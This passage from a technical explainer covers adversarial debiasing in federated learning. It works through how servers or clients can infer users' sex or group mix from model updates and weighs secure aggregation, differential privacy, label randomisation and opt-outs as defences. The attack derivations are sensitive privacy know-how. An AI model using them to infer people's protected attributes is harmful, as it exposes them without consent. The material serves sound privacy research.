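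$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_i\ln D_i+(1-s_i)\ln(1-D_i)\right]$$

When *b* changes, *D* changes at the rate *D*(1 − *D*). A man's record therefore contributes −(1 − *D*) to the gradient for *b*, and a woman's record contributes *D*. Both equal *D* − *s*, so the average over the client's records is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\bar D-\bar s$$

Here $\bar D$ is the adversary's mean prediction and $\bar s$ is the client's true share of men. The server can calculate the gradient from the bias the client returns. If the step size is 0.1 and the bias goes from 0 to 0.03, the gradient was −0.30. With a mean prediction of 0.50, the share of men is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80.

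The server does not have the client's records, so it has to estimate the mean prediction, which it could do by running similar public records through the encoder and adversary. It doesn't need the estimate if the client has only one group. The prediction always lies between 0 and 1, so the gradient is negative for a phone whose records all belong to a man and positive for one whose records all belong to a woman. In the two-phone example, the man's phone returned a bias of 0.5 and the woman's returned −0.5, so the server could have inferred both people's sex from the signs.

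Several local steps don't hide the user's sex. Every step on a man's phone raises the adversary's bias term and every step on a woman's phone lowers it, so the total change has the same sign as the first step. Momentum doesn't alter that, because it averages gradients that all have the same sign. For a client with both groups, the server needs a small correction. Suppose the representations average zero and reveal nothing about sex, the bias term starts at 0, and the client takes ten steps of size 0.1.

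| Client's true share of men | Bias after ten steps | Share estimated as if the gradient never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 95% |
| 80% | 0.27 | 77% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | −0.27 | 23% |
| 0% | −0.45 | 5% |

The estimates are slightly off because the mean prediction changes with the bias. A server that has the step size and the number of steps can simulate the ten steps for different shares of men and pick the share that best fits the client's update. If the client trains until the bias stops changing, the calculation is simpler, because σ(*b*) then equals the share of men.

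Changing the form of the adversary does little to hide a client's group mix. With more than two groups, each output has its own bias, whose gradient is the mean predicted probability of that group minus the group's true share, so the server can estimate the client's share of every group. An adversary without a bias term still leaks information if the inputs to its last layer are never negative, as is the case after a ReLU. A men-only client can then only raise that layer's weights, and a women-only client can only lower them. FADE's squared loss multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which changes its size but not its sign.

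### Why successful debiasing does not stop the leak

The gradient for the adversary's bias term, *b*, depends on the client's sex labels even if the representation contains no information about sex. In that case, the best the adversary can do is give everyone the same probability of being a man, σ(*b*). Suppose five phones take part, three belonging to men and two to women, and this probability is 0.6. Each man's phone computes a gradient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and each woman's phone computes 0.6. The five gradients add up to zero, so *b* does not change, but the sign of each phone's update still reveals its owner's sex.

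Successful debiasing makes the server's estimate more accurate for clients with both groups. When the adversary relies on the representation, the server has to guess the mean prediction. Once the adversary ignores the representation, the mean prediction is σ(*b*) for every client, and the server knows *b* because it sent that value to the clients. A malicious server could get the same effect at any time by setting the adversary's weights to zero.

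Hong and colleagues write that in FADE the group information remains unknown to other parties, including the server. No client sends its group label, so the claim is correct about what clients explicitly send. But in the published algorithm, the server receives each client's adversary separately before averaging, so an honest-but-curious server can infer the group from the update. The claim holds against the server only in these cases:

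- The client opts out and returns the adversary unchanged. It must do so from the start, because a person's sex doesn't change and one revealing update is enough.
- The server sees only the sum of many clients' updates, as with secure aggregation, and the clients in the sum don't all belong to one group.
- The client adds enough noise to hide the sign, as with differential privacy.

Other clients learn less because they receive only the average, but they can infer a lot from it when few clients take part. In FADE's census experiment, two clients trained in each round and the server moved halfway towards their average. Suppose both clients have equal weight, the shared bias starts at 0, and a client with men's records returns 0.05. If the next shared bias is 0.025, the other client must also have returned 0.05, so it has men's records. If it is 0, the other client returned −0.05 and has women's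 records. In a round of 100 phones, a participant could estimate only how many of the other 99 belong to men.

### What the encoder's update reveals

Keeping the adversary on the client prevents the most direct leak, but the encoder's update still contains the reversed gradient. We can show this by working backwards through the earlier hand-worked round. There, *c* is the average of *xs*, which measures how closely job history matches sex. The northern bank received *e* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, and returned *e* = 1.01 and *p* = 0.54 after one step of size 0.1.

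1. The predictor rose by 0.04, so its gradient was −0.4. That gradient equals 0.5 minus the average of *xy*, so the average of *xy* is 0.9.
2. The task gradient for the encoder is therefore 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.2.
3. The encoder rose by 0.01, so the gradient it used was −0.1. With λ = 1, the adversary's gradient for the encoder must have been −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1.
4. That gradient equals 0.5 × (0.5 − *c*), so *c* is 0.7.

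The server now knows that job history matches sex for 85% of the northern bank's applicants, although the bank never sent its adversary. The server can infer this only if it knows the adversary's weight, *a*. RESFL resets the clients' adversaries each round, so a server that knows the initial parameters knows every client's adversary at the start of each round. A private adversary that carries over between rounds would be harder to guess.

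RESFL's fairness score can also leak information about a client. If a client calculates it only over the groups it has, a client with a single group always reports exactly zero.

Wasif and colleagues argue that as the representation loses information about the attribute, the accuracy of every attribute inference attack falls to chance. They give chance accuracy as 1 − 1/*K* for *K* groups, but that is the error rate. For ten skin tones, chance accuracy is 10%, not 90%. More importantly, their argument covers only attacks that take the representation as input. An update also depends on the attribute labels that the client used in training, so a perfectly invariant representation doesn't guarantee a safe update.

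Real networks have many parameters and clients take many steps, so the equations rarely have such a neat solution. Experiments give a better idea of the risk. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists several attacks on updates, tested mostly on small image datasets. One accurately recovers private training labels from gradients, and another is an attribute inference attack that is hard to detect.

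*Whispers of Data* (Ma et al., 2025) distinguishes attribute inference, which targets characteristics such as a person's gender or age, from label distribution inference, which estimates how common each label is in a client's training data. In adversarial debiasing, the adversary's labels are the sensitive attribute, so the two largely coincide. Research on label distribution inference is therefore relevant to adversarial debiasing even if the labels in its experiments are unrelated to demographics.

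*PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that trained a shared cyberattack detector on 15 classes of network traffic, with a different mix of classes at each site. An attacker who could read each site's update estimated its mix with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the truth, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The attack failed for a server that had only one of two secret shares of each update. The model had 2,319 parameters, so it is closer in size to a small adversary than to a large encoder.

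Removing names from updates may not be enough either. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on a system where clients add noise to their updates and a shuffling step hides who sent each one. The attacker infers coarse properties of a client's data and links updates from the same client across rounds by their similarity. Linking is especially useful for inferring an attribute that never changes, because the attacker can combine guesses from many rounds. If the noise limits an attacker to guessing a phone owner's sex correctly 60% of the time in each round, a majority vote over 25 independent rounds is right about 85% of the time.

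RESFL more than halved the success rate of attribute inference, but Wasif and colleagues' results suggest that the adversary isn't the reason. The attack succeeded 14.3% of the time with the uncertainty loss alone and 14.6% with the adversary alone. The adversary did help against membership inference, which is guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. That attack succeeded 33.4% of the time without the adversary and 10.3% with only the adversary. No run had both components switched off, so the lower attribute inference rate could come from other changes, such as the new output layer or the way the server weights clients.

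### A client that imitates another client's data

A malicious client can also exploit the shared adversary. In 2017 Briland Hitaj and colleagues showed that a participant in collaborative training could train an image generator against the shared classifier. The generator learned to produce images resembling those in a class that only the victim had. The attacker then labelled these images as a different class, which made the victim's training capture finer details of the real images.

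A FADE client would have a more convenient tool, because the shared adversary already learns how groups differ. Suppose the victim is the only client in group 1, the attacker is the only client in group 2, and they take part equally often. The best adversary outputs $D=p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, so the attacker can calculate how the victim's representations are distributed:

$$p_1(z)=p_2(z)\,\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$$

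The attacker knows $p_2$ because it chose its own data. If 10% of the attacker's representations fall in some region and the adversary outputs 0.8 there, then 0.1 × 0.8/0.2 = 40% of the victim's representations fall in that region. To imitate the victim's records, the attacker would train a generator to produce outputs that, once encoded by the shared encoder, the adversary assigns to group 1 with high probability.

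Hong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, reasoning that if adversarial training can match two groups, a malicious user can match its data to a victim's. They cite an earlier experimental study of such an attack and do not run one themselves. But their theorem is about representations, and two very different records can have the same representation, so matching the victim's representations doesn't necessarily reproduce the victim's records. If many clients belong to group 1, the attacker learns about the average of their data, not one person's. The most exposed client is one that makes up a whole group, like the single female client in FADE's census experiment.

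They also point out that the attacker learns less as more users opt out. However, unequal participation makes debiasing harder.

### Does a fairer final model leak more?

Researchers disagree about how much the updates reveal, partly because they measure different kinds of leakage. The evidence most favourable to fairness concerns attribute inference from predictions. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, prove that an attacker who sees only yes-or-no decisions can reach a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each group) of at most ½(1 + the demographic parity gap). In the loan example, where the gap was 26 points, the limit is 63%, and the adversary that guessed "man" for every approved applicant reaches it. If the gap were 5 points, the limit would be 52.5%.

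They also tested adversarial debiasing on four datasets, covering income, criminal reoffending, use of medical care and photographs of faces. On the census data, the attack inferred race from an ordinary model's scores with a balanced accuracy of 61%, and sex with 68%. Adversarial debiasing brought the attack's balanced accuracy close to 50% on all four datasets, but significantly reduced the model's own accuracy. Training a model to satisfy equalized odds by another method did not stop the attack, which makes sense because equalized odds allows approval rates to differ between groups.

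An attacker with access to representations can do much better. Aalmoes and colleagues describe earlier work by Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov, who trained an attack model to infer a sensitive attribute from a model's outputs or internal representations, even though the attribute was not an input. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar attack. The models classified photographs of celebrities as smiling or not, and the attacker tried to infer gender. The training set had a 9:1 gender ratio.

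| What the attacker sees | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, fair model | Accuracy, both models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Representations | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

The fair model hid gender from an attacker who saw only its predictions, but barely hid it from one who saw its representations. It was trained on blends of examples from the two groups, so these results don't show how well training with an adversary attached to the representation would have hidden gender. Tian and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but they reported only attacks that used the trained model's predictions.

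The last column shows the more worrying result for federated learning. The fairness method changes predictions differently for each group, so comparing the ordinary model with the debiased one reveals which group each person belongs to. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get both models by watching an online service before and after its owner corrects a bias. In a federation, the server and any client that takes part both during and after FADE's warm-up receive both models without any special effort.

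Knowing that a model is fair can also help an attacker. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who has the model's predictions and every column of the training data except the sensitive one, such as sex. The attacker first guesses each person's sex from the other columns. Suppose the model approves 40% of the people guessed to be men and 30% of those guessed to be women, but the attacker knows that the real rates are equal. Some guesses must be wrong, so the attacker changes as few as possible, starting with the least certain, until the rates match.

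On the census data, this correction raised the attacker's accuracy from 81.4% to 85.8% when the model satisfied demographic parity. On a larger set of income records with race as the attribute, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.4%. The correction helped more when the fairness constraint was tighter. With equal opportunity the gain was under half a point, because that criterion doesn't constrain predictions for people with the unfavourable label. Most of the attacker's accuracy comes from the other columns, though, since an attacker with no access to the model reached 80.8% on the census data.

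The attack by Ferry and colleagues needs only the fairness criterion and how closely the model meets it, and they report that an attacker can estimate this information. Aalmoes and colleagues somewhat overstate these requirements when they object that the attacker must know which fairness algorithm the developer used, which developers are unlikely to reveal. Their objection is weaker still in a federation, where every client runs the fairness training itself. The two papers are compatible because a fair prediction reveals little about one person's sex, but knowing that all the predictions are fair together limits the possible combinations of sexes across a whole dataset.

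The case that fairness increases leakage is strongest for membership inference. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained decision trees on law school records with and without an equalized odds constraint. Without the constraint, the model did worst on a subgroup that made up 2.7% of the records. The constraint raised the attack's accuracy on this subgroup from 71.1% to 81.8%, but on the largest subgroup only from 51.0% to 51.5%. The model's own accuracy on the small subgroup rose from 43.4% to 54.3% on training records but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new ones, so the model met the constraint mostly by memorising individuals.

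Tian and colleagues found that fairness training made membership attacks less accurate on average, contrary to the earlier study, which they criticise for relying mainly on decision trees and one type of attack. On the smile classifier, attack accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%. The reduction was largest for adversarial training and for methods that add fairness constraints. However, an attacker with both the ordinary and the fair model reached 60.6%.

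Averages can hide a rising risk for a small group. In Chang and Shokri's experiment with neural networks on synthetic data, training for fairness raised the attack's accuracy by 6.9 points for a subgroup with about 2% of the records and lowered it by 1.5 to 2 points for the others. The average risk, weighted by subgroup size, fell by about 1.7 points. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) likewise finds that models consistently leak more about minority subgroups. Some fairness methods reduced that risk, and others shifted it unevenly between subgroups.

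The effect also depends on how a method achieves fairness. Chang and Shokri found that adjusting a finished model's decisions, instead of retraining it, lowered the risk for the worst-off subgroup from 63.9% to 55%, because the model did not fit that subgroup any more closely. An adversary might have a similar effect, since it makes groups alike by removing information, not by forcing the model to fit a small group better. Tian and colleagues' results for adversarial training are consistent with this, but they cover the training set as a whole.

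In Wasif and colleagues' federated experiment, FairFed raised the success rate of attribute inference from 44.3% under FedAvg to 52.6%, and that of membership inference from 33.4% to 44.1%. RESFL lowered both rates compared with FedAvg, with membership inference falling to 20.9%.

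## Which protections limit that leakage, and what do they cost?

Developers have four main ways to stop a client's updates from revealing its group. They can keep the adversary on the client, let the server see only sums of updates, add random noise, or let clients skip the adversarial training. Each protects against only some observers, and most also weaken the debiasing.

### Keeping the adversary on the client

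A private adversary needs no extra communication, but it closes only the most direct leak, because the server can still study the encoder's update.

Keeping only some of a model's layers private, on the client, can still reduce leakage. *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021) tested this against an attacker who trained a classifier to infer users' gender and body mass index from their updates to an ordinary model. Private layers protected users better than adding noise to each update, with a difference of 5% to 10% in the attack's accuracy on one dataset of motion-sensor readings. The attack also became more accurate when clients made more passes over their own data, so taking fewer local steps may reduce leakage as well as client drift.

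Keeping the adversary local reduces fairness because of the limits described earlier, so it suits organisations whose own records include every group. Other clients have to share the adversary, so they need a way to hide their updates.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Each client adds a secret number, or mask, to its update, and the clients choose masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three phones each return a change in the adversary's bias, +0.5 for a man or −0.5 for a woman, multiplied by 100 to give a whole number. The protocol keeps only the last three digits of every result.

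| Phone | Change in bias | Mask | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's | +50 | 312 | 362 |
| Woman's | −50 | 874 | 824 |
| Second man's | +50 | 814 | 864 |
| Sum, last three digits | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The server learns nothing from 824 alone, because the mask could have been any number. But it can tell from the sum that two of the three phones belong to men, because three values of +50 or −50 add up to 50 only when two of them are positive. In general, the server still learns the group share of the cohort (the clients that took part in the round).

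This matters most when cohorts are small or one group dominates. If men and women are equally common, five phones picked at random all belong to people of the same sex 6% of the time. In a large population that is 94% women, ten phones all belong to women 54% of the time. A cohort of one gets no protection, and in a cohort of two, each client can work out the other's update. Hong and colleagues used cohorts of one and two in several experiments.

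Even large cohorts can leak over time, because their membership changes. Suppose a man counts as +1 and a woman as −1. If phones A and B sum to 0, B and C sum to 0, and A and C sum to 2, then A and C belong to men and B to a woman. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, used this idea in an attack that a server can run while following the protocol. The server trains a simple classifier on its own data to recognise updates with a particular property. The classifier reduces each update to one number, and the number for a sum of updates is the sum of their numbers, so the server can estimate each client's number from many rounds of sums.

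In Kerkouche and colleagues' experiments, 10 of 50 clients trained in each round, and five of the 50 held a particular record. In one test, the attack identified those five with an F1 score of 79% after 120 rounds. It needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients, and it became less accurate as the number of clients grew. They did not try to infer demographic groups, but that may be easier because the change in the adversary's bias is already a single number and a person's sex is the same in every round. Hong and colleagues' census experiment had at most nine clients and ran for 8,000 rounds, so secure aggregation would probably not have hidden their groups. With a million phones that each took part once or twice, the server would have far too few sums to solve for any individual.

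Secure aggregation does not reduce accuracy, and Kerkouche and colleagues describe the extra computation as small. However, the server can no longer inspect individual updates, so most defences against sabotage stop working. The server also cannot raise the weight of a particular client. Instead, each client can multiply its update by a weight and send the result along with the weight, and the server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the weights. RESFL's fairness weights could work this way, but the server would have to trust each client to report its score honestly. FADE's squared loss avoids this problem because each client applies it during its own training.

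The protocol also assumes that the server is honest. According to *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), a malicious server can recover information about individual clients no matter how many take part. Kerkouche and colleagues reply that clients can detect or prevent such active attacks with cryptographic checks on the server's work.

### Clipping and noise

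Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can change what a system releases. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one unit and any set *S* of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose the guarantee covers replacing all of a man's data with a woman's, and an attacker initially considers the man and the woman equally likely. If δ is negligible, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and over 99.99% for ε = 10.

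The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, describe each step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient by shrinking it if its length exceeds a bound *C*. With *C* = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
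3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to *C*.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

Clipping limits how much any one record can change the sum, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

This gives a record-level guarantee, which suits a bank, where each record is usually one customer. It hides whether a customer is a man or a woman, but not the bank's overall share of men. It does little to hide a phone user's sex, which is the same in every record on the phone. The participants in Hong and colleagues' health experiment had 39 records each on average. A guarantee of ε = 1 for one record weakens to ε = 39 for all 39, which is no practical protection.

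A phone needs a client-level privacy guarantee, which covers all its data at once. In *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022), each client clips its whole gradient and adds noise to its parameters before sending them. The server could add the noise instead, which would take less noise in total, but it would receive every update without noise.

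### Many rounds undo the noise of one

Suppose a man's phone shifts the adversary's bias up by 0.1 of the noise's standard deviation in each round, and a woman's phone shifts it down by the same amount. An attacker adds up the noisy changes and guesses "man" if the total is positive. After *R* rounds the signal is *R* times as large but the noise is only √*R* times as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1√*R*.

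| Rounds in which the phone takes part | Ratio of signal to noise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% |
| 400 | 2 | 98% |

These figures assume that the signal is constant, which is roughly true of the adversary's bias even after debiasing has succeeded.

The same effect appears in speech emotion recognition. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition in Federated Learning Settings* (2021), noise stopped an attacker from inferring a speaker's gender from one round's update. When the privacy setting was weak (ε = 1000), the attacker could still infer it from several rounds of updates.

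A developer can plan for this by adding more noise from the start. In the 2022 speech study, the noise is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds require twice as much noise.

### Why noise weakens the adversary

The noise has to hide changes in the adversary's bias term, which stay large, but debiasing depends on the signal in *a*, the weight that distinguishes the groups, and that signal shrinks. In the earlier example, a man's phone had an average representation of 0.6 and a woman's had 0.2. Their bias terms moved by +0.5 and −0.5, and their average *a* was 0.1. Once the encoder has brought the average representations to 0.42 and 0.38, the same step still moves the bias terms by ±0.5 but gives an average *a* of only 0.01.

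For the bias signal to be 0.1 of the noise's standard deviation, as in the table above, the standard deviation must be 5. If every phone adds noise at that level, the noise in the average over *n* phones has a standard deviation of 5/√*n*. If the server sees only the secure sum, each phone can add a small share of the noise so that the total has a standard deviation of 5, which becomes 5/*n* in the average.

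| Difference between the groups' averages | Useful signal in *a* | Phones needed for the noise to equal the signal, if each adds full noise | Phones needed with secure aggregation and shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 250,000 | 500 |

The calculation shows why developers might combine the two protections, and why noise can stop the adversary from detecting the small differences that remain between groups. The adversary can average out the noise over many rounds, but an attacker can do the same. Small federations have the most difficulty, and Kerkouche and colleagues note that a few companies training together usually cannot offset the accuracy lost to noise.

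### Randomising the sensitive attribute

Instead of adding noise to its updates, a client can use a false group label some of the time. *FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with randomised response. For an attribute with two values, the client uses the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the other value otherwise. With ε = 1, the label is true 73% of the time.

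False labels make unfairness harder to detect. In the loan example, the model approved 62% of 500 men and 36% of 500 women. With 27% of the labels flipped, the approval rates appear as 55% and 43%, so a gap of 26 points looks like 12. With ε = 0.1, it looks like 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues' condition for when privacy hides a gap is too optimistic. For two groups, it implies that a gap more than twice the permitted size is always detectable, even if the labels are completely random.

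Their tests used six small computers as clients, and age as the sensitive attribute on the census data. Privacy and fairness together raised the time per round from 320 to 410 milliseconds and traffic from 3,584 to 3,900 kilobytes. In their table, FedPF is the second least discriminatory method at the two strictest privacy settings, although they write that it remains the least discriminatory method tested even under strict privacy. At ε = 0.01, the gap was 0.711 for FedPF and 0.853 for plain FedAvg, with standard deviations of about 0.19. A two-valued label would be correct only 50.2% of the time at that setting, so the difference may be due to chance.

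Randomised response could work with an adversary if a phone randomises its label once and keeps the result. The attacker could then be at most 73% sure of the owner's sex from the label's effects, however many rounds pass, although the other data might still reveal it. If the phone randomises the label of each record separately, an attacker who learns the phone's share of "man" labels can guess the majority label, which is right 99.9% of the time with 39 records. FedPF's pseudocode draws new labels for every batch, which would also let an attacker average out the flips.

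### Why small groups lose most

Clipping reduces large gradients, and small groups often have the largest ones because the model fits them badly. According to *SoftAdaClip* (2025), this pulls the average gradient towards the majority's direction. Noise also affects small groups more. If 100 clients with a clipping bound of 1 include 95 women and 5 men, the women can contribute up to 95 to the sum and the men only 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 is small compared with the women's maximum contribution but twice the men's. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses both effects theoretically and adds a third cause, differences in how strong the groups' features are.

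Zhao and colleagues illustrate clipping by estimating the mean of a dataset in which 60% of the records are 0 and 40% are 1, so the true mean is 0.4. With a fixed clipping bound of 0.3, the estimate settles at 0.2, and with a bound of 0.1 it settles at 0.07. Some methods adjust the bound during training, which in this example shrinks it until the estimate is 0 and the minority records have no influence.

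The same thing can happen to an adversary. In the earlier example, a rare group took part 5% of the time and the best adversary gave it a probability of 0.05 when the groups matched. If the bias is the only parameter and each client clips its gradient at 0.1, the adversary's output falls to 0.005. A representation twice as common in the rare group then raises the output by only half a percentage point instead of 4.5 points. Clipping also undoes most of the benefit of FADE's squared loss, which raises the output to 0.23 without clipping but only to 0.07 with it.

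Zhao and colleagues propose setting a minimum for the clipping bound, which they tested on one machine without an adversary. They used a dataset of clothing pictures and one of handwritten digits, in which the digit 8 had about 600 training examples and the other digits about 6,000 each. On both datasets, the minimum raised worst-class accuracy by over 10 points compared with adjustable clipping and by 5 points compared with a fixed bound. On the census data, it improved accuracy for both women and men. They also warn that a private model can score well on demographic parity just because it is uninformative, so a developer should check accuracy for each group as well as the parity gap.

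### Measured costs in a federation

Wasif and colleagues' main test of RESFL, on the FACET photographs, also included several methods that add noise. PUFFLE combines noise with a fairness penalty, and PFU-FL adapts its weights to balance privacy, fairness and accuracy.

| Method | Mean average precision | Equal opportunity gap | Attribute inference success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.638 | 0.236 | 44.3% |
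| FedAvg with record-level DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 0.461 | 0.288 | 26.3% |
| PUFFLE | 0.419 | 0.298 | 29.1% |
| PFU-FL | 0.395 | 0.345 | 25.5% |
| RESFL | 0.665 | 0.196 | 18.3% |

Noise alone cut the success of attribute inference by 18 points but made the detector much less accurate and widened the fairness gap. RESFL did better on all three measures, but its privacy result comes from a single attack. It lacks the formal guarantee of differential privacy, which limits every attack, including future ones.

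The losses are not always this large. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026), simulated attribute inference attacks succeeded 48% to 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The demographic parity gap also fell from 0.248 to 0.031 in a model trained across 30 hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care. The model gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived 86% of the time.

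### How many clients can opt out

A client that opts out of adversarial training reveals nothing through the adversary. It still trains the main model, so its group keeps some influence on the task. Removing the client altogether would be worse because, as *Fairis* (2026) explains, that also removes the demographic subgroup the client serves.

The theory gives no fixed number of clients at which debiasing stops working. If men and women opt out at the same rate, the best adversary doesn't change, and the reversed gradient only gets smaller, which a higher λ can offset. Unequal rates cause the harm. The table assumes that all the women keep training the adversary while some men leave. The middle column covers a representation that is twice as common among men, and the last column uses the earlier example in which two-thirds of one group and one-third of the other have a long job history.

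| Men who still train the adversary | Rise in the best adversary's output for a typically male representation | How much removing the job-history difference lowers the encoder's objective, relative to no opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17 points | 67% |
| 20% | 12 points | 34% |
| 10% | 8 points | 18% |
| 5% | 4 points | 10% |
| 1% | 1 point | 2% |

Half the men can therefore leave without making the adversary less sensitive to this representation. Once fewer than a fifth remain, the adversary's sensitivity falls almost in proportion to their number, though the squared loss partly offsets this. Hong and colleagues varied how often clients trained at all, so their experiments do not directly test clients that keep training the encoder but skip the adversary.

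Opting out can also leak information about a client's group. If 50% of men and 10% of women opt out, and the groups are the same size, a client that opts out belongs to a man 83% of the time. The server can spot these clients because they return the adversary unchanged. Secure aggregation would hide which clients opted out.

### Which protections work against which observers

| Protection | Server | Other clients | People with the finished model | Tested with a fairness adversary in the works above |
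|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary stays on the client | Can still study any encoder update it receives | Never receive the adversary | No added protection | Yes, in LG-FedAvg and RESFL |
| Secure aggregation | Learns the cohort's group share, and may single out clients over many rounds | No added protection | No added protection | No |
| Client-level noise, added by clients | Protection weakens with each round | The same | The same | No |
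| Client-level noise, added by the server | No protection | Protection weakens with each round | The same | No |
| Record-level noise, added by clients | Can still infer a client's group mix | Cannot single out a record | Cannot single out a record | No |
| One permanent random flip of the label | Cannot be sure of the true label | The same | The same | No |
| Opting out | Gets no adversarial signal, but can see who opted out | Get no adversarial signal | No signal from that client's adversary | Only as unequal participation, in FADE |

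Hong and colleagues write that adding differential privacy noise during training would strictly protect privacy in FADE, but they did not test this. Wasif and colleagues leave combining RESFL with secure aggregation and calibrated noise to future work. Existing experiments combine noise with other fairness methods. *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) trains neural networks under differential privacy with a group fairness constraint. FedPF's "auditor" is a number that raises the penalty for unfairness and does not predict anyone's group. In vertical federation, *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* uses a server-side adversary and noisy summaries of representations in two separate baselines. FairVFL pairs an adversary with a privacy protection, but it is also vertical, so the threat is different because clients send representations to the server.

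## What changes when another organisation holds the sensitive attribute?

In every design so far, the organisation that trains the encoder also knows the sensitive attribute of at least some of its own records. In vertical federation, one organisation may train an encoder while another holds the sensitive attribute. Suppose an online retailer and a video service know what a city's residents buy and watch, a bank knows which of them repaid a loan, and an insurer knows their sex and age. The retailer and the video service have the encoders, but only the insurer can train an adversary. They therefore have to send their customers' representations to the insurer, which has to send back the adversary's gradients.

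Some problems of horizontal federation disappear. Each part of the model has only one copy, so the server has no copies to average. The insurer has customers of both sexes, so training doesn't push its adversary to predict the same sex for everyone. Privacy becomes harder to protect, though, because the organisations match their records person by person before training, and each row of numbers they exchange corresponds to one identifiable customer.

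There is little research on this case. Salazar and colleagues found only one work on group fairness in vertical federation, and *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that real-world use of vertical federation of any kind remains limited. The idea of an outside organisation holding the demographic data is more common. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes three jobs for it: assessing a model's fairness, giving the developer high-level information about the dataset, and preprocessing the data to reduce bias. Training an adversary requires more involvement, because the organisation must communicate with the others for every batch.

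### One training step in FairVFL

Tao Qi and colleagues designed *FairVFL* for this situation. It needs a server that everyone trusts, in addition to the platforms that hold the data. With the four organisations above, one training step on a batch of 32 customers goes as follows.

1. The retailer and the video service each encode their data about the 32 customers. They send the server a local representation of each customer, which is a list of 400 numbers.
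2. The server combines each customer's local representations into one unified representation, *z*, using an attention network that learns how much weight to give each of them.
3. The server adds noise to *z* and sends it to the bank. The bank predicts repayment, updates its predictor and returns the gradient of the task loss for *z*.
4. A small network on the server, the mapper, compresses *z* into a protected representation, *q*. This has 32 numbers when the attribute is sex and 64 when it is age. The mapper should keep what *z* reveals about the attribute and discard the rest.
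5. The server trains another network, the contrastive discriminator, to work out which of two unified representations produced a given *q*. The mapper then takes a step that makes this harder.
6. The server sends *q* to the insurer, whose adversary (the bias discriminator) guesses the customer's sex from it. The adversary takes a step to lower its error, and the insurer returns the gradient for *q*. The server uses this gradient to make the mapper more helpful to the adversary.
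7. The server recalculates *q* with the improved mapper and sends it again. The insurer returns a new gradient, and the server traces it back through the mapper to *z*.
8. The server multiplies this gradient by −λ, adds the task gradient and updates its attention network. It sends the retailer and the video service the gradients for their local representations, and they update their encoders.

The server repeats steps 4 to 7 for age, with a separate mapper and adversary.

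Step 5 needs a second candidate for each customer, ideally someone of the same sex. If the discriminator cannot distinguish two women using *q*, then *q* reveals little about either customer beyond her sex. The server has no data on sex, so it ranks the other customers in the batch by how similar their *q* is to the customer's and picks one of the top five at random.

Qi and colleagues combine everything into one total loss:

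$$L = L_{\text{task}}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i L_i^{a}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\gamma_i L_i^{c}$$

There are *m* sensitive attributes. $L_i^a$ is the adversary's error on attribute *i*, $L_i^c$ is the contrastive discriminator's error, and the weights λ and γ control debiasing and privacy protection. The formula is only a summary, because each part of the model trains on a different piece of it:

| Part | Location | Lowers | Raises |
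|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders and attention network | Retailer, video service, server | Task loss | Adversary's loss |
| Predictor | Bank | Task loss | |
| Mapper | Server | Adversary's loss | Contrastive loss |
| Contrastive discriminator | Server | Contrastive loss | |
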